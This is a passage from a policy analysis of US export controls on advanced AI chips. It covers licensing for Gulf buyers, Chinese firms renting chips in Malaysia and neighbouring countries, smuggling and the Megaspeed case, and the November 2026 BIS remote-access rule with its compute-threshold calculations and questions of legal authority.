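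The license requirement may not cover everyone who trains on the chips, because the regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, and that does not clearly include a remote customer. BIS has since addressed Chinese renters in its November rule.

Some of the unpublished terms might go further. BIS could have written a limit on training into G42's or Humain's license, but no public account suggests that it did, and the reported conditions of Microsoft's license concerned only people and places. The contract between Microsoft and G42 covers "responsible AI" and requires G42 to comply with American regulations as they evolve. If Washington restricted training, Microsoft might argue that G42 had to obey, though that would be harder if the restriction applied only to work inside the United States. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the duty to comply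 covers all of G42's work or only its use of Microsoft's technology.

The lack of a training limit in these terms does not show that Washington would tolerate forbidden training in the Gulf, because BIS has had no domestic limit to extend abroad. If Congress passed one, BIS could write a matching control on how buyers use chips, like its 2022 control for supercomputers in China. Such a control normally applies when someone ships or transfers a chip, so it would stop new supplies to an offender, but chips already installed could keep running. BIS could instead change the conditions of an existing license for Humain, and Congress could regulate OpenAI or Microsoft directly. US control would be weakest over chips that G42 bought without a license, as long as G42 remained an Emirati company.

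G42's monitoring system could help with enforcement if it works as the embassy describes. A system that tracks every workload would have a good chance of detecting a customer that used tens of thousands of chips for weeks. But its stated purpose is to confirm that only authorized users have access, and an approved company doing a forbidden training run would pass that check.

### The dispute over why Washington agreed

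In its preamble, BIS justifies the July rule by citing the UAE's defense partnership with the United States, its role in the war against Iran, its system for controlling sensitive trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in America. So there is little dispute that military support and investment helped the UAE get better access. The Wall Street Journal's sources say that after the war began, Emirati officials lobbied the White House directly, pointing to the trade benefits India had received after becoming a major defense partner in 2016. An American official told the paper that the UAE's decision to fight had shown it was a reliable ally.

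The dispute is mainly about the Trump family's business interests. Four days before the president's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Trump later reported income of $263 million from the sale. MGX also used USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin (a digital currency designed to hold a steady value), to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the July rule and called on Lutnick to testify about it. At a House hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, also a Democrat, said it "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme."

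The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the hearing that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump family members or World Liberty executives. The public evidence consists of payments and their timing. Nobody has produced a document or a witness showing that the family's deals influenced the rule, and the war alone could plausibly explain it. But Kessler could speak only for his own conversations, and the money went to the family of the president whose administration made the decision.

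Some critics object on security grounds. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that being a good partner against Iran does not show that the UAE can keep a data center secure.

If Washington grants chip access partly in return for unrelated favors, it might overlook a breach for the same reasons, or withdraw access over a quarrel unrelated to AI. A company planning a forbidden training run in Abu Dhabi would have to guess how well the American and Emirati governments would get along during the run. The UAE has some bargaining power because it invests in American AI companies, and because Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, which own shares in G42, have influence in Washington.

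Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, about three months before G42's approval expires, and will be able to call Kessler and Lutnick to defend any renewal.

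## Chinese companies' use of rented chips in Malaysia and nearby countries

The United States wrote its terms for the Gulf mainly to keep Chinese companies away from American chips. It placed few restrictions on Southeast Asia until November 2026, and Chinese companies rented many chips there. This is the closest thing to a test of the relocation argument, because in October 2022 the United States barred a group of companies from buying the chips they wanted while several nearby countries could still get them.

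### Why renting looked lawful when buying did not

The 2022 rules stopped Nvidia from shipping its best chips to China. In October 2023, BIS also began requiring sellers to get a license to ship an advanced chip to a third country if it was "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. Without a license, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could not buy H100s for its own data center in Malaysia or in Beijing.

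When a Chinese company rents chips, a Malaysian or Singaporean operator buys them, installs them in its own building and sells time on them. The customer's engineers log in remotely, upload their data and download the finished weights. According to The National Law Review (2026), the 2023 rule did not specify whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. Chinese companies and their suppliers took that as permission, and Nvidia said publicly that the rules allowed such clouds "by design."

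Washington had chances to end the practice. The Diffusion Rule would have treated renting restricted chips to Chinese customers abroad as a violation, according to Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of restricted chips. The Senate had not acted on the bill by mid-November. The House vote suggests that members did not think Commerce clearly had this power already.

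When BIS issued its rule on remote access in November 2026, it claimed that the 2023 rule had already covered rentals where Chinese companies were a data center's main users. Renting had appeared lawful, and BIS had tolerated it, but some past suppliers may now face a dispute about whether their rentals were lawful.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100, but kept the presumption that Chinese-owned buyers in other countries would be refused. By early 2026, a Chinese company could therefore hope to import an H200 to Shanghai but not to own one in Johor. In Johor it could still rent a B200, which is more than twice as fast, without anyone having to apply for a license.

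Direct sales did not replace renting. China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in January 2026, and the American licensing records that Representative Mast published in November cover nearly 879,000 chips, but neither figure measures deliveries. Few chips seem to have been sold, since Chinese companies were still competing for rented chips abroad in November.

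### From small leases to a planned cluster of 36,000 chips

Tom's Hardware's *ByteDance to sidestep US sanctions by renting Nvidia GPUs in the cloud* describes an early report of large-scale renting, in which The Information said ByteDance planned to spend up to $7 billion on access to Nvidia chips abroad in 2025. At about $1.30 an hour per chip, $7 billion would have rented about 615,000 H100s for the whole year. Tom's Hardware doubted that Asia and the Middle East had that many to rent out, and ByteDance denied The Information's report.

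In February 2025, Aolani Cloud, then little more than a year old, began renting H100s in Malaysia to ByteDance. In April, Washington restricted exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Jacobs, citing a November 2025 Financial Times report, describes a steady shift of Chinese training work to foreign data centers since April. A data center executive in Singapore called it "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

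The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* relays a 2026 Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance and Aolani were planning a cluster of about 36,000 Nvidia B200s, costing more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* says that Aolani then had only about $100 million of hardware and that it was unclear who would pay for the rest. ByteDance and its partners had reportedly made initial payments, but this doesn't show that the cluster was working.

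A cluster of that size could have trained a large model. A B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At the 35 percent efficiency assumed earlier for GB300s, 36,000 B200s could perform 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations in ninety days. That is more than twice California's frontier threshold and nearly as many as G42 could perform with the 35,000 GB300s that Washington approved. G42 had to wait for a license, but Aolani probably did not need one because shipments to Malaysia typically required none.

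### How much the Chinese companies rented

As a rough first indication, the National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly cited as top-ten importers of AI chips, but it does not identify who compiled the rankings.

Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* uses monthly statistics from Taiwan, which ships many of the servers, to show that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. The category includes laptops as well as AI servers. Buyers may also have hurried to beat the Diffusion Rule's May deadline, and some of the machines may have gone on to other countries. The first big jump came in December 2023, soon after Washington tightened its controls, which suggests a link.

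The most commonly quoted figure for Malaysia is that about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of data centers serves the Chinese market. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* attributes this to unnamed people in the industry. Nobody has measured the share, and Malaysia does not require data centers to disclose their end users. The figure also covers data centers of every kind. If all 700 megawatts powered recent Nvidia chips, Epoch AI's ratio would give about 840,000 H100-equivalents, but much of the capacity runs ordinary cloud services.

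Several industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance alone leases about 90 percent of the computing capacity in Johor. Johor has roughly 60 percent of Malaysia's data centers, so that would be about 54 percent of the national total. This is close to the "half" estimate, but the two estimates could easily come from the same people. The 90 percent figure fits other evidence less well than the "half" estimate does. TikTok's share of DayOne's bookings, mentioned earlier, is less than half of 90 percent, and the source for that share also said that four of DayOne's five largest customers were not Asian. Bookings include future capacity, so both accounts could be true at different dates.

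Nvidia also reportedly limits its cloud partners' Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. The Straits Times does not explain how Nvidia checks this. A percentage cap does not limit the size of any one customer's cluster, because a partner with a large business elsewhere could rent tens of thousands of chips to a Chinese company. Aolani had $100 million of other hardware, so if ByteDance had rented all 36,000 B200s, nearly all of Aolani's business would have been Chinese, well above the cap.

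ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, have tried to estimate how many chips Chinese companies use remotely in all countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every possible source and separately estimated how much computing Chinese models need. Both methods gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026. ChinaTalk claimed only that the figure was right to within a factor of ten, and it named remote access and smuggling as the main unknowns. It published a new estimation model in November, in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

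| Estimate | All compute available to China, in H100-equivalents | Rented abroad | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million | About 1 million | Over a third |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 4.6 million | 1 million | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 6 million | 1.2 million | About a fifth |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for end of 2027 | 8.8 million | 2.8 million | 32% |

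The April figure for rented chips and the November total are calculated from ChinaTalk's shares. The three estimates for 2026 all put rented compute at roughly a million H100-equivalents but differ widely on the rest of China's compute. The agreement on rented compute is weaker evidence than it looks, because no operator publishes its customer list and the researchers probably rely on many of the same press reports. The 2027 forecast came with a call to tighten access to foreign clouds, so it presumably assumes that this access stays open.

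Rented chips matter more for training than their share suggests. ChinaTalk finds that they are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips, and estimates that they provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models.

### Models reported as trained abroad

The Financial Times report cited people familiar with the work, who said that parts of the large training runs for Alibaba's Qwen models and ByteDance's Doubao models took place in foreign data centers. Accounts of the hardware differ. Jacobs describes chips related to the H100 and A100, while Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) names the weaker H20. Both accounts are consistent with training having moved offshore, but they imply different capabilities for the offshore clusters.

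A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the Beijing company, which makes the Kimi models, rents the computing power for its training and prefers foreign providers (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Moonshot reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power, because it could not find enough capacity in China.

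Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, argues that six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. ChinaTalk, which reports his analysis, notes that Chinese companies can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them. His method cannot show whether the developers rented or smuggled the chips.

All of this evidence comes from anonymous sources or outside inference, not from the developers' own technical papers. It makes it very likely that several leading Chinese companies have trained models offshore, but it does not show how much of any one model's training happened in Malaysia.

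Unlike the others, DeepSeek reportedly kept its training in China. It had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the strictest export bans and now works closely with Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer.

### Diversion of chips to China

In diversion, unlike renting, the chips themselves leave the host country for a buyer who is not allowed to have them. Diversion was illegal throughout the period, whatever the legal status of renting.

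According to the US government, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips. The largest known case began in March 2026 with charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others. Prosecutors allege that a company based in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that a substantial portion went to China. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) notes that no court has convicted the defendants.

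Malaysian seizures have been smaller. According to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026), customs officers stopped 30 servers worth about $12 million in October and 72 in June.

Some chips did reach China, including a rack of 72 GB300 chips. In late November reporters traced it to a data center in Shanghai. Its Taiwanese maker, Gigabyte, said at a press conference that it had sent the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 with all the required permits. Gigabyte has asked the customer for an explanation, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

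Nobody knows how much equipment gets past export controls in total. But while Washington allowed it, renting had clear advantages for a company planning a large training run, because the chips were already in a working cluster and suppliers could repair them.

### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, shows how hard it can be to separate the two practices. It began in 2023 as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming company and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. According to Bloomberg figures repeated in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, almost twice the planned cost of ByteDance's Malaysian cluster.

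American officials suspect that Megaspeed sent some of this hardware to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, the department inspected the company with Singaporean officers, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the investigation. The two departments' joint statement of November 16, 2026 announced no charges against the company, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

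Singapore's police investigated Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They found insufficient evidence of this but warned her for playing down her role in the company, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that its business is lawful, that it complies with American export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

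The case became a political scandal in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair, and The New York Times reported that it was with Alice Huang (no relation), whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Reuters could not verify the spying claim, and China rejects it.

On November 23, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, so they need a license for American goods and will probably not get one. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, which is not a finding of guilt. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, report that one of the six is a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips.

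Critics from both parties asked why Commerce had taken so long to blacklist Megaspeed. In The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), the Republican senator Pete Ricketts says the department "still needs to explain" the delay. The investigation was about two years old, but the listing came only two weeks after the scandal broke. At least in this case, the company's access to chips seems to have depended as much on political attention as on the evidence.

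### What happened when Washington stopped tolerating it

Chinese companies expected a crackdown, and by November 12 they were trying to reserve Nvidia chips abroad. One large Chinese cloud provider was debating whether to lock in capacity. BIS published its rule on remote access on November 16, and the rule took effect on November 19.

The effects were quick. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Bankers told The Straits Times that lenders had already paused about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers. Bloomberg has since reported spare computing capacity in the region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

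But many rented chips are probably still running. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some existing operators have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue. A three-month training run that began in mid-November could finish by then.

Some of the work may now move again. Moonshot has stepped up its search for chips in Europe, although the new rule applies there too. The largest companies are looking to Chinese suppliers. Renting abroad had been a "crucial workaround," according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget for 2027, at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion), to Chinese suppliers. According to Mint's *China's AI race*, those suppliers cannot make enough chips to meet demand. Paul Triolo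 of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 will show whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

### What carries over to a ban on training

The episode supports part of the relocation argument. Companies that lost access to chips at home did find them abroad, and they used them for some of their most important work. But ByteDance's first reported lease in Malaysia did not begin until 28 months after the October 2022 controls, and the larger shift came later still. The data centers now exist, so a second wave could move faster.

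The companies also did not have to send staff abroad, because engineers in China could run a cluster in Johor over a network. Remote operation removes much of the staffing problem that a haven would otherwise face, but only if the engineers' own government does not object. For example, US police could still arrest an American researcher in California who ran a forbidden training job in Johor.

Most of the reported leases were in countries near China, but the renters may have chosen these countries more because US export restrictions were looser there than because they were close. The 2023 license requirement covered the Gulf but not Malaysia and its neighbors.

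The American restriction limited who could buy the chips, but training Qwen or Doubao was legal in China, Malaysia and the United States. A Malaysian operator that rented chips to ByteDance was not hosting work that its own government or China's considered dangerous. Under a general ban on large training runs, the same operator would be hosting work that many governments might want to stop, and its customer would have trouble selling the resulting model.

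The tenants also risked little, unlike an American developer that defied a ban at home. Their chance of being cut off seemed low, because Washington had let renting continue for years. Being cut off would also have done them little further harm, since the United States already refused to sell them its best chips and they could still sell their models in China.

The Chinese government also supported its companies, though it wanted them to buy Chinese chips. Semafor described Beijing as forcing AI firms to do so. The government had no reason to punish them for training models abroad.

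In one respect, a ban would be harder to enforce than the controls on Chinese companies. An operator can look up a customer's headquarters and owners, but it can't learn from a company register what the customer is training.

The episode also bears on the overtaking argument. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that Chinese developers have stayed about six months behind only with American help, including chips rented abroad. If so, the United States could slow its own companies and lose less of its lead than opponents of a slowdown fear, provided that it also kept rented chips out of Chinese developers' reach. But the Institute for Progress attributes the small gap partly to *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Chinese companies can distill American models without renting restricted chips.

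## The November 2026 United States rule on remote access to chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended US tolerance of chip rentals with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule it released in mid-November that took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and can still revise it. The official text uses "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence because an executive order requires it. The term does not refer to the superintelligence that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

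Earlier chip controls mostly governed who could receive chips. This rule also covers how foreign data centers use them, so it is probably the closest existing model for controlling forbidden training in a host country.

### When a data center's customers trigger a license

The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies when someone ships advanced chips to a foreign data center or transfers them within a foreign country. The shipper needs a license if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, companies from China, Macau or any other D:5 country access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

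Suppose a server maker sells 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips to a cloud operator in Frankfurt. Shipments to Germany do not normally need a license, so the seller's duty depends on the operator's customers. The seller has to obtain the operator's records of its customer checks, including checks on whether anyone from a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Under American export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a restricted use, and the seller must resolve the doubt before it ships.

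Suppose the operator has no Chinese customers when the chips arrive, but a year later rents 500 of them to a company in Beijing. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within Germany, even though the chips don't move. The operator needs a license for it, even if another company imported the chips. A seller that ships without a license must warn the buyer about this requirement.

The rule also covers indirect customers. If a Singaporean company with no Chinese owners rents the Frankfurt chips and trains a model for a Chinese client, the chips are being used "for" that client. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that sellers will therefore have to look beyond a data center's direct customers to anyone those customers train or provide models for. On a broad reading, the rule could even cover a company that only sells a Chinese client the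 use of a finished model.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between connected sites. BIS adds together the chips in "linked data centers," which share computing resources or workloads and operate as one system. A digital connection is enough to link them. But the threshold would apply separately to two unrelated operators, so a Chinese company could rent just under it from each and use one cluster for experiments and the other to serve customers. Running a single training job across both clusters would probably link them.

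No license exceptions apply, and American companies that run data centers abroad are not exempt. Microsoft would need a license to rent a large cluster in Malaysia to ByteDance. G42 would need one too, because the approved entities in the UAE must still follow the part of the regulations that contains section 744.24. BIS reviews applications case by case, a softer standard than the presumption of denial it kept in January 2026 for Chinese-owned companies that want to own chips outside China.

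The rule's text does not cover data centers in the United States, because installing a chip there is not an export, as The National Law Review points out. A Chinese company may therefore still be able to rent a large cluster in Texas, though American authorities could shut it down much more easily there than in Johor.

### Existing rentals and the exemption for recommendation systems

Data centers that gave restricted companies more than the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions." WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition operators without a license would be breaking. The clearest penalty is the loss of future chips, which would matter more to an operator that wants to expand than to one that has all the hardware it needs.

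The exemption for recommendation systems could be important for ByteDance, since TikTok depends on software that chooses which videos to show. To qualify, a system must be exclusively designed and used to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. It cannot generate new content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. But the same chips can rank videos and train a chatbot, and the report does not show what they are computing. An operator or inspector checking a claim to the exemption would have to examine what the chips are running.

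### How much training fits under 12,000,000 TPP

BIS counts speed in trillions of operations a second when it calculates TPP, so dividing by 16 gives the speed at 16-bit precision:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations a second.

The National Law Review converts the threshold into chip counts. An H100 scores 15,832, so 757 of them stay below the threshold and 758 cross it, as do 334 B200s or 223 B300s. A data center could provide three of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks, but not four. At the power consumption in Humain's October order, 222 B300s would need about half a megawatt. In May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centers of more than 10 megawatts, about 20 times as much.

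Using the training-compute formula and the same 35 percent efficiency as before, ninety days at the threshold give

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is a fifth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. The table shows how long a cluster at the threshold would take to complete several runs from earlier sections.

| Run or limit | Operations | Time at the threshold |
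|---|---|---|
| Limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 44 days |
| K2-Horizon 375B, Abu Dhabi | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 106 days |
| Falcon 180B, Abu Dhabi | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 168 days |
| K2-V2, Abu Dhabi | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 278 days |
| EU systemic risk; Sanders and Casar bill | 10²⁵ | 441 days |
| California's frontier threshold | 10²⁶ | 12 years |
| Grok 4, by Epoch AI's estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | 60 years |
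| Rough size of a 2026 frontier run | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 300 years |

These times depend on the chips and how efficiently they run. Training partly with 8-bit numbers could cut the times by up to half. B300s would take about a third longer because their TPP score is high compared with their 16-bit speed.

A Chinese company that stayed below the threshold could not train a frontier model in a useful amount of time, but it could train a model like K2-Horizon's flagship in three and a half months. It could also fine-tune existing models, which takes far less computing. Falcon-H1R used 256 H100s, about a third of the number the threshold allows.

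The large rentals that prompted the rule far exceed its threshold. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance reportedly planned to use in Malaysia total about 1.3 billion TPP, 108 times the threshold. The 7,000 it considered in Indonesia would be 21 times the threshold.

The threshold limits a cluster's speed but not how long a customer can use it. A customer who ran 757 H100s for fifteen months could pass 10²⁵ operations without a license. A commercial developer would rarely want to do this, since its model might be out of date by the time training finished, but a project with another purpose might accept the delay.

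A much smaller cluster can also need a license if a Chinese company is the main customer. BIS reads its 2023 rule as covering any Chinese company that uses more than half of a data center's computing capacity. A Chinese company that rented 600 of a data center's 1,000 H100s would therefore be below the new threshold but still covered by the older rule.

### The five countries that now need licenses

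The rule also requires a license to ship chips to or within Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in these countries. For each application, BIS will consider the effect on American security, how well the country controls its own exports, and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list.

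The requirement does not apply if the recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. In return, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), the report must include the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. BIS will gradually build a record of where American companies' new chips are in these five countries, although the reports will not show what the chips are used for.

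The exemption is likely to give American companies control of more of Malaysia's new capacity, because Google can bring chips to Johor by filing reports while YTL needs a license. Congress could regulate those American companies directly if it later restricted training, so the rule makes Malaysia less attractive as a haven even for work that has nothing to do with China. Companies headquartered in Britain or Canada now also need licenses in Johor, and Washington could attach conditions on training to those licenses.

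BIS also warns governments that tolerating evasion could have consequences, including import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, a worse status in the export control system, and Entity List designations for the people and companies involved. The warning is a direct threat to a host that avoids learning what its tenants are doing, but it covers only evasion of this rule, not other restricted work that a host might tolerate.

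Ordering custom chips would not be an easy way around the licenses. Chip factories must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data center chip unless they can show otherwise. The rule removes some of the ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is in China, in another country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five newly listed countries. Group D:4 includes Saudi Arabia and Qatar, so this would also apply to a Saudi company that designed its own AI chip.

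### The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally repeals the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, which included a worldwide license requirement, country caps and special authorizations for data center operators. BIS still claims jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they go, even after a foreign company builds them into its own servers. It also kept the license requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and a separate requirement for the UAE that exempts approved buyers.

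The Diffusion Rule was looser than its replacement in one respect, since it let companies ship up to 26.9 million TPP to a customer each year without a license, more than twice the new threshold. That allowance applied to the chips a customer received, while the new threshold applies to the computing power a data center makes available to restricted companies.

The repeal also ended the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights, and the November rule doesn't replace it. That control depended on the size of the training run, so it could have covered a developer of almost any nationality. If a Chinese company gets past the restrictions on renting chips and trains a model in Indonesia, the November rule doesn't separately stop it from downloading the weights.

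### Whether BIS has the power to do this

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a notice on another subject, the Act lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of *items*, and restrict them when they serve an end use that threatens American security or foreign policy. Someone who rents a chip over a network does not receive an item.

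BIS used to hold the same view. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, it said that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale adds that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it assumed it needed a new law to regulate remote access. Only the House has passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

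The legal doubt is stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. When a seller ships new chips to a data center that serves Chinese companies, BIS is restricting an export because of its end use, which the Act clearly allows. When an operator changes customers, BIS has to argue that a chip has been transferred even though its owner and location have not changed. That argument has some basis, since an end-use control would be easy to evade if it stopped applying on delivery. BIS's case is weakest for rentals that began before November, because neither the chips nor their use has changed.

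BIS wants companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves, but its reading of that rule is also disputed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable." BIS's 2009 and 2014 advice supports the companies, as does the fact that Washington let large rentals continue for years. BIS can reply that its advice concerned cloud computing in general, and that the 2023 rule specifically restricted chips "for" Chinese companies.

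A court may not settle the matter soon. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's export rules from the statute that companies normally use to challenge a federal agency. Data center operators that depend on Nvidia chips also have little reason to sue the agency that approves their shipments.

Where chip exports need a license, BIS can limit remote access more safely under the law by making the limits a condition of the license. It did something similar in January 2026, when its rule allowing some chip sales to China required buyers to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). Since November, most new shipments to non-American operators in Malaysia have also needed a license, so BIS can attach the same kind of condition. The dispute over its authority matters more in places like Germany and Japan, where operators usually need no license, and for chips installed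 before the November rule.

Politics could also weaken enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that the administration was divided over issuing the rule. The Commerce Department, which includes the bureau, must enforce and defend a rule that two other parts of the government wrote.

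### First reactions

Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in an interview on November 25, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The investment ministry was holding talks with Washington, and he expected the two sides to find common ground. He played down the effect on the economy, saying that Western companies dominate the large cloud data centers in Malaysia and mostly use them for their own needs. That is hard to reconcile with the industry estimates that Chinese demand fills about half of the country's capacity, unless he was leaving out the operators that rent space to others.

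CIMB, a Malaysian bank, expects Malaysia to lose more than any other country in Southeast Asia. In its worst case, data centers suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction, which would lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That is a small loss for an economy that grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which may help explain why the government is cooperating. The risk to investment is larger, because data center and cloud projects made up 123.5 billion of the 350.4 billion ringgit in investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year.

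Companies seem to have reacted faster than governments. Moonshot's deal was dropped, and loans for Malaysian projects were paused. Law firms advising the industry concentrate on the practical burden. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule may affect companies that finance data centers, as well as those that own or supply them. It advises these companies to review their customers' ownership before the 90 days end.

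The firms disagree on some details. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the restriction as covering anyone located in a listed country or owned or controlled from there. The official text bases the license requirement on headquarters, and mentions ownership and control in explaining what sellers must check. Under that text, a seller dealing with a Singapore company that has a large Chinese minority shareholder would have to ask about the shareholder, but the company would not count as Chinese if its ultimate parent was outside China.

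Morrison Foerster expects the threshold's size and the method of adding up linked sites to be major topics in the comments. Operators with many connected data centers have the most reason to object, because a few small Chinese customers at different sites could together exceed 12,000,000 TPP.

### What a rule against forbidden training would need

BIS justifies the rule by the harm that advanced models could do, including by aiding the use of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation. But the license requirement depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing. A Canadian company could rent every chip at DayOne's Nusajaya campus and train a model that the Sanders and Casar bill would forbid, and section 744.24 would not apply. An operator would need a license to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, even for training a harmless translation model.

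A new control on forbidden training could still reuse much of the rule's design. It could count linked sites together, treat a change of use as a new event requiring permission, and presume the worst when an operator refuses to answer. BIS has also shown, more clearly than in earlier controls on use, that it is willing to claim authority over chips after they are installed.
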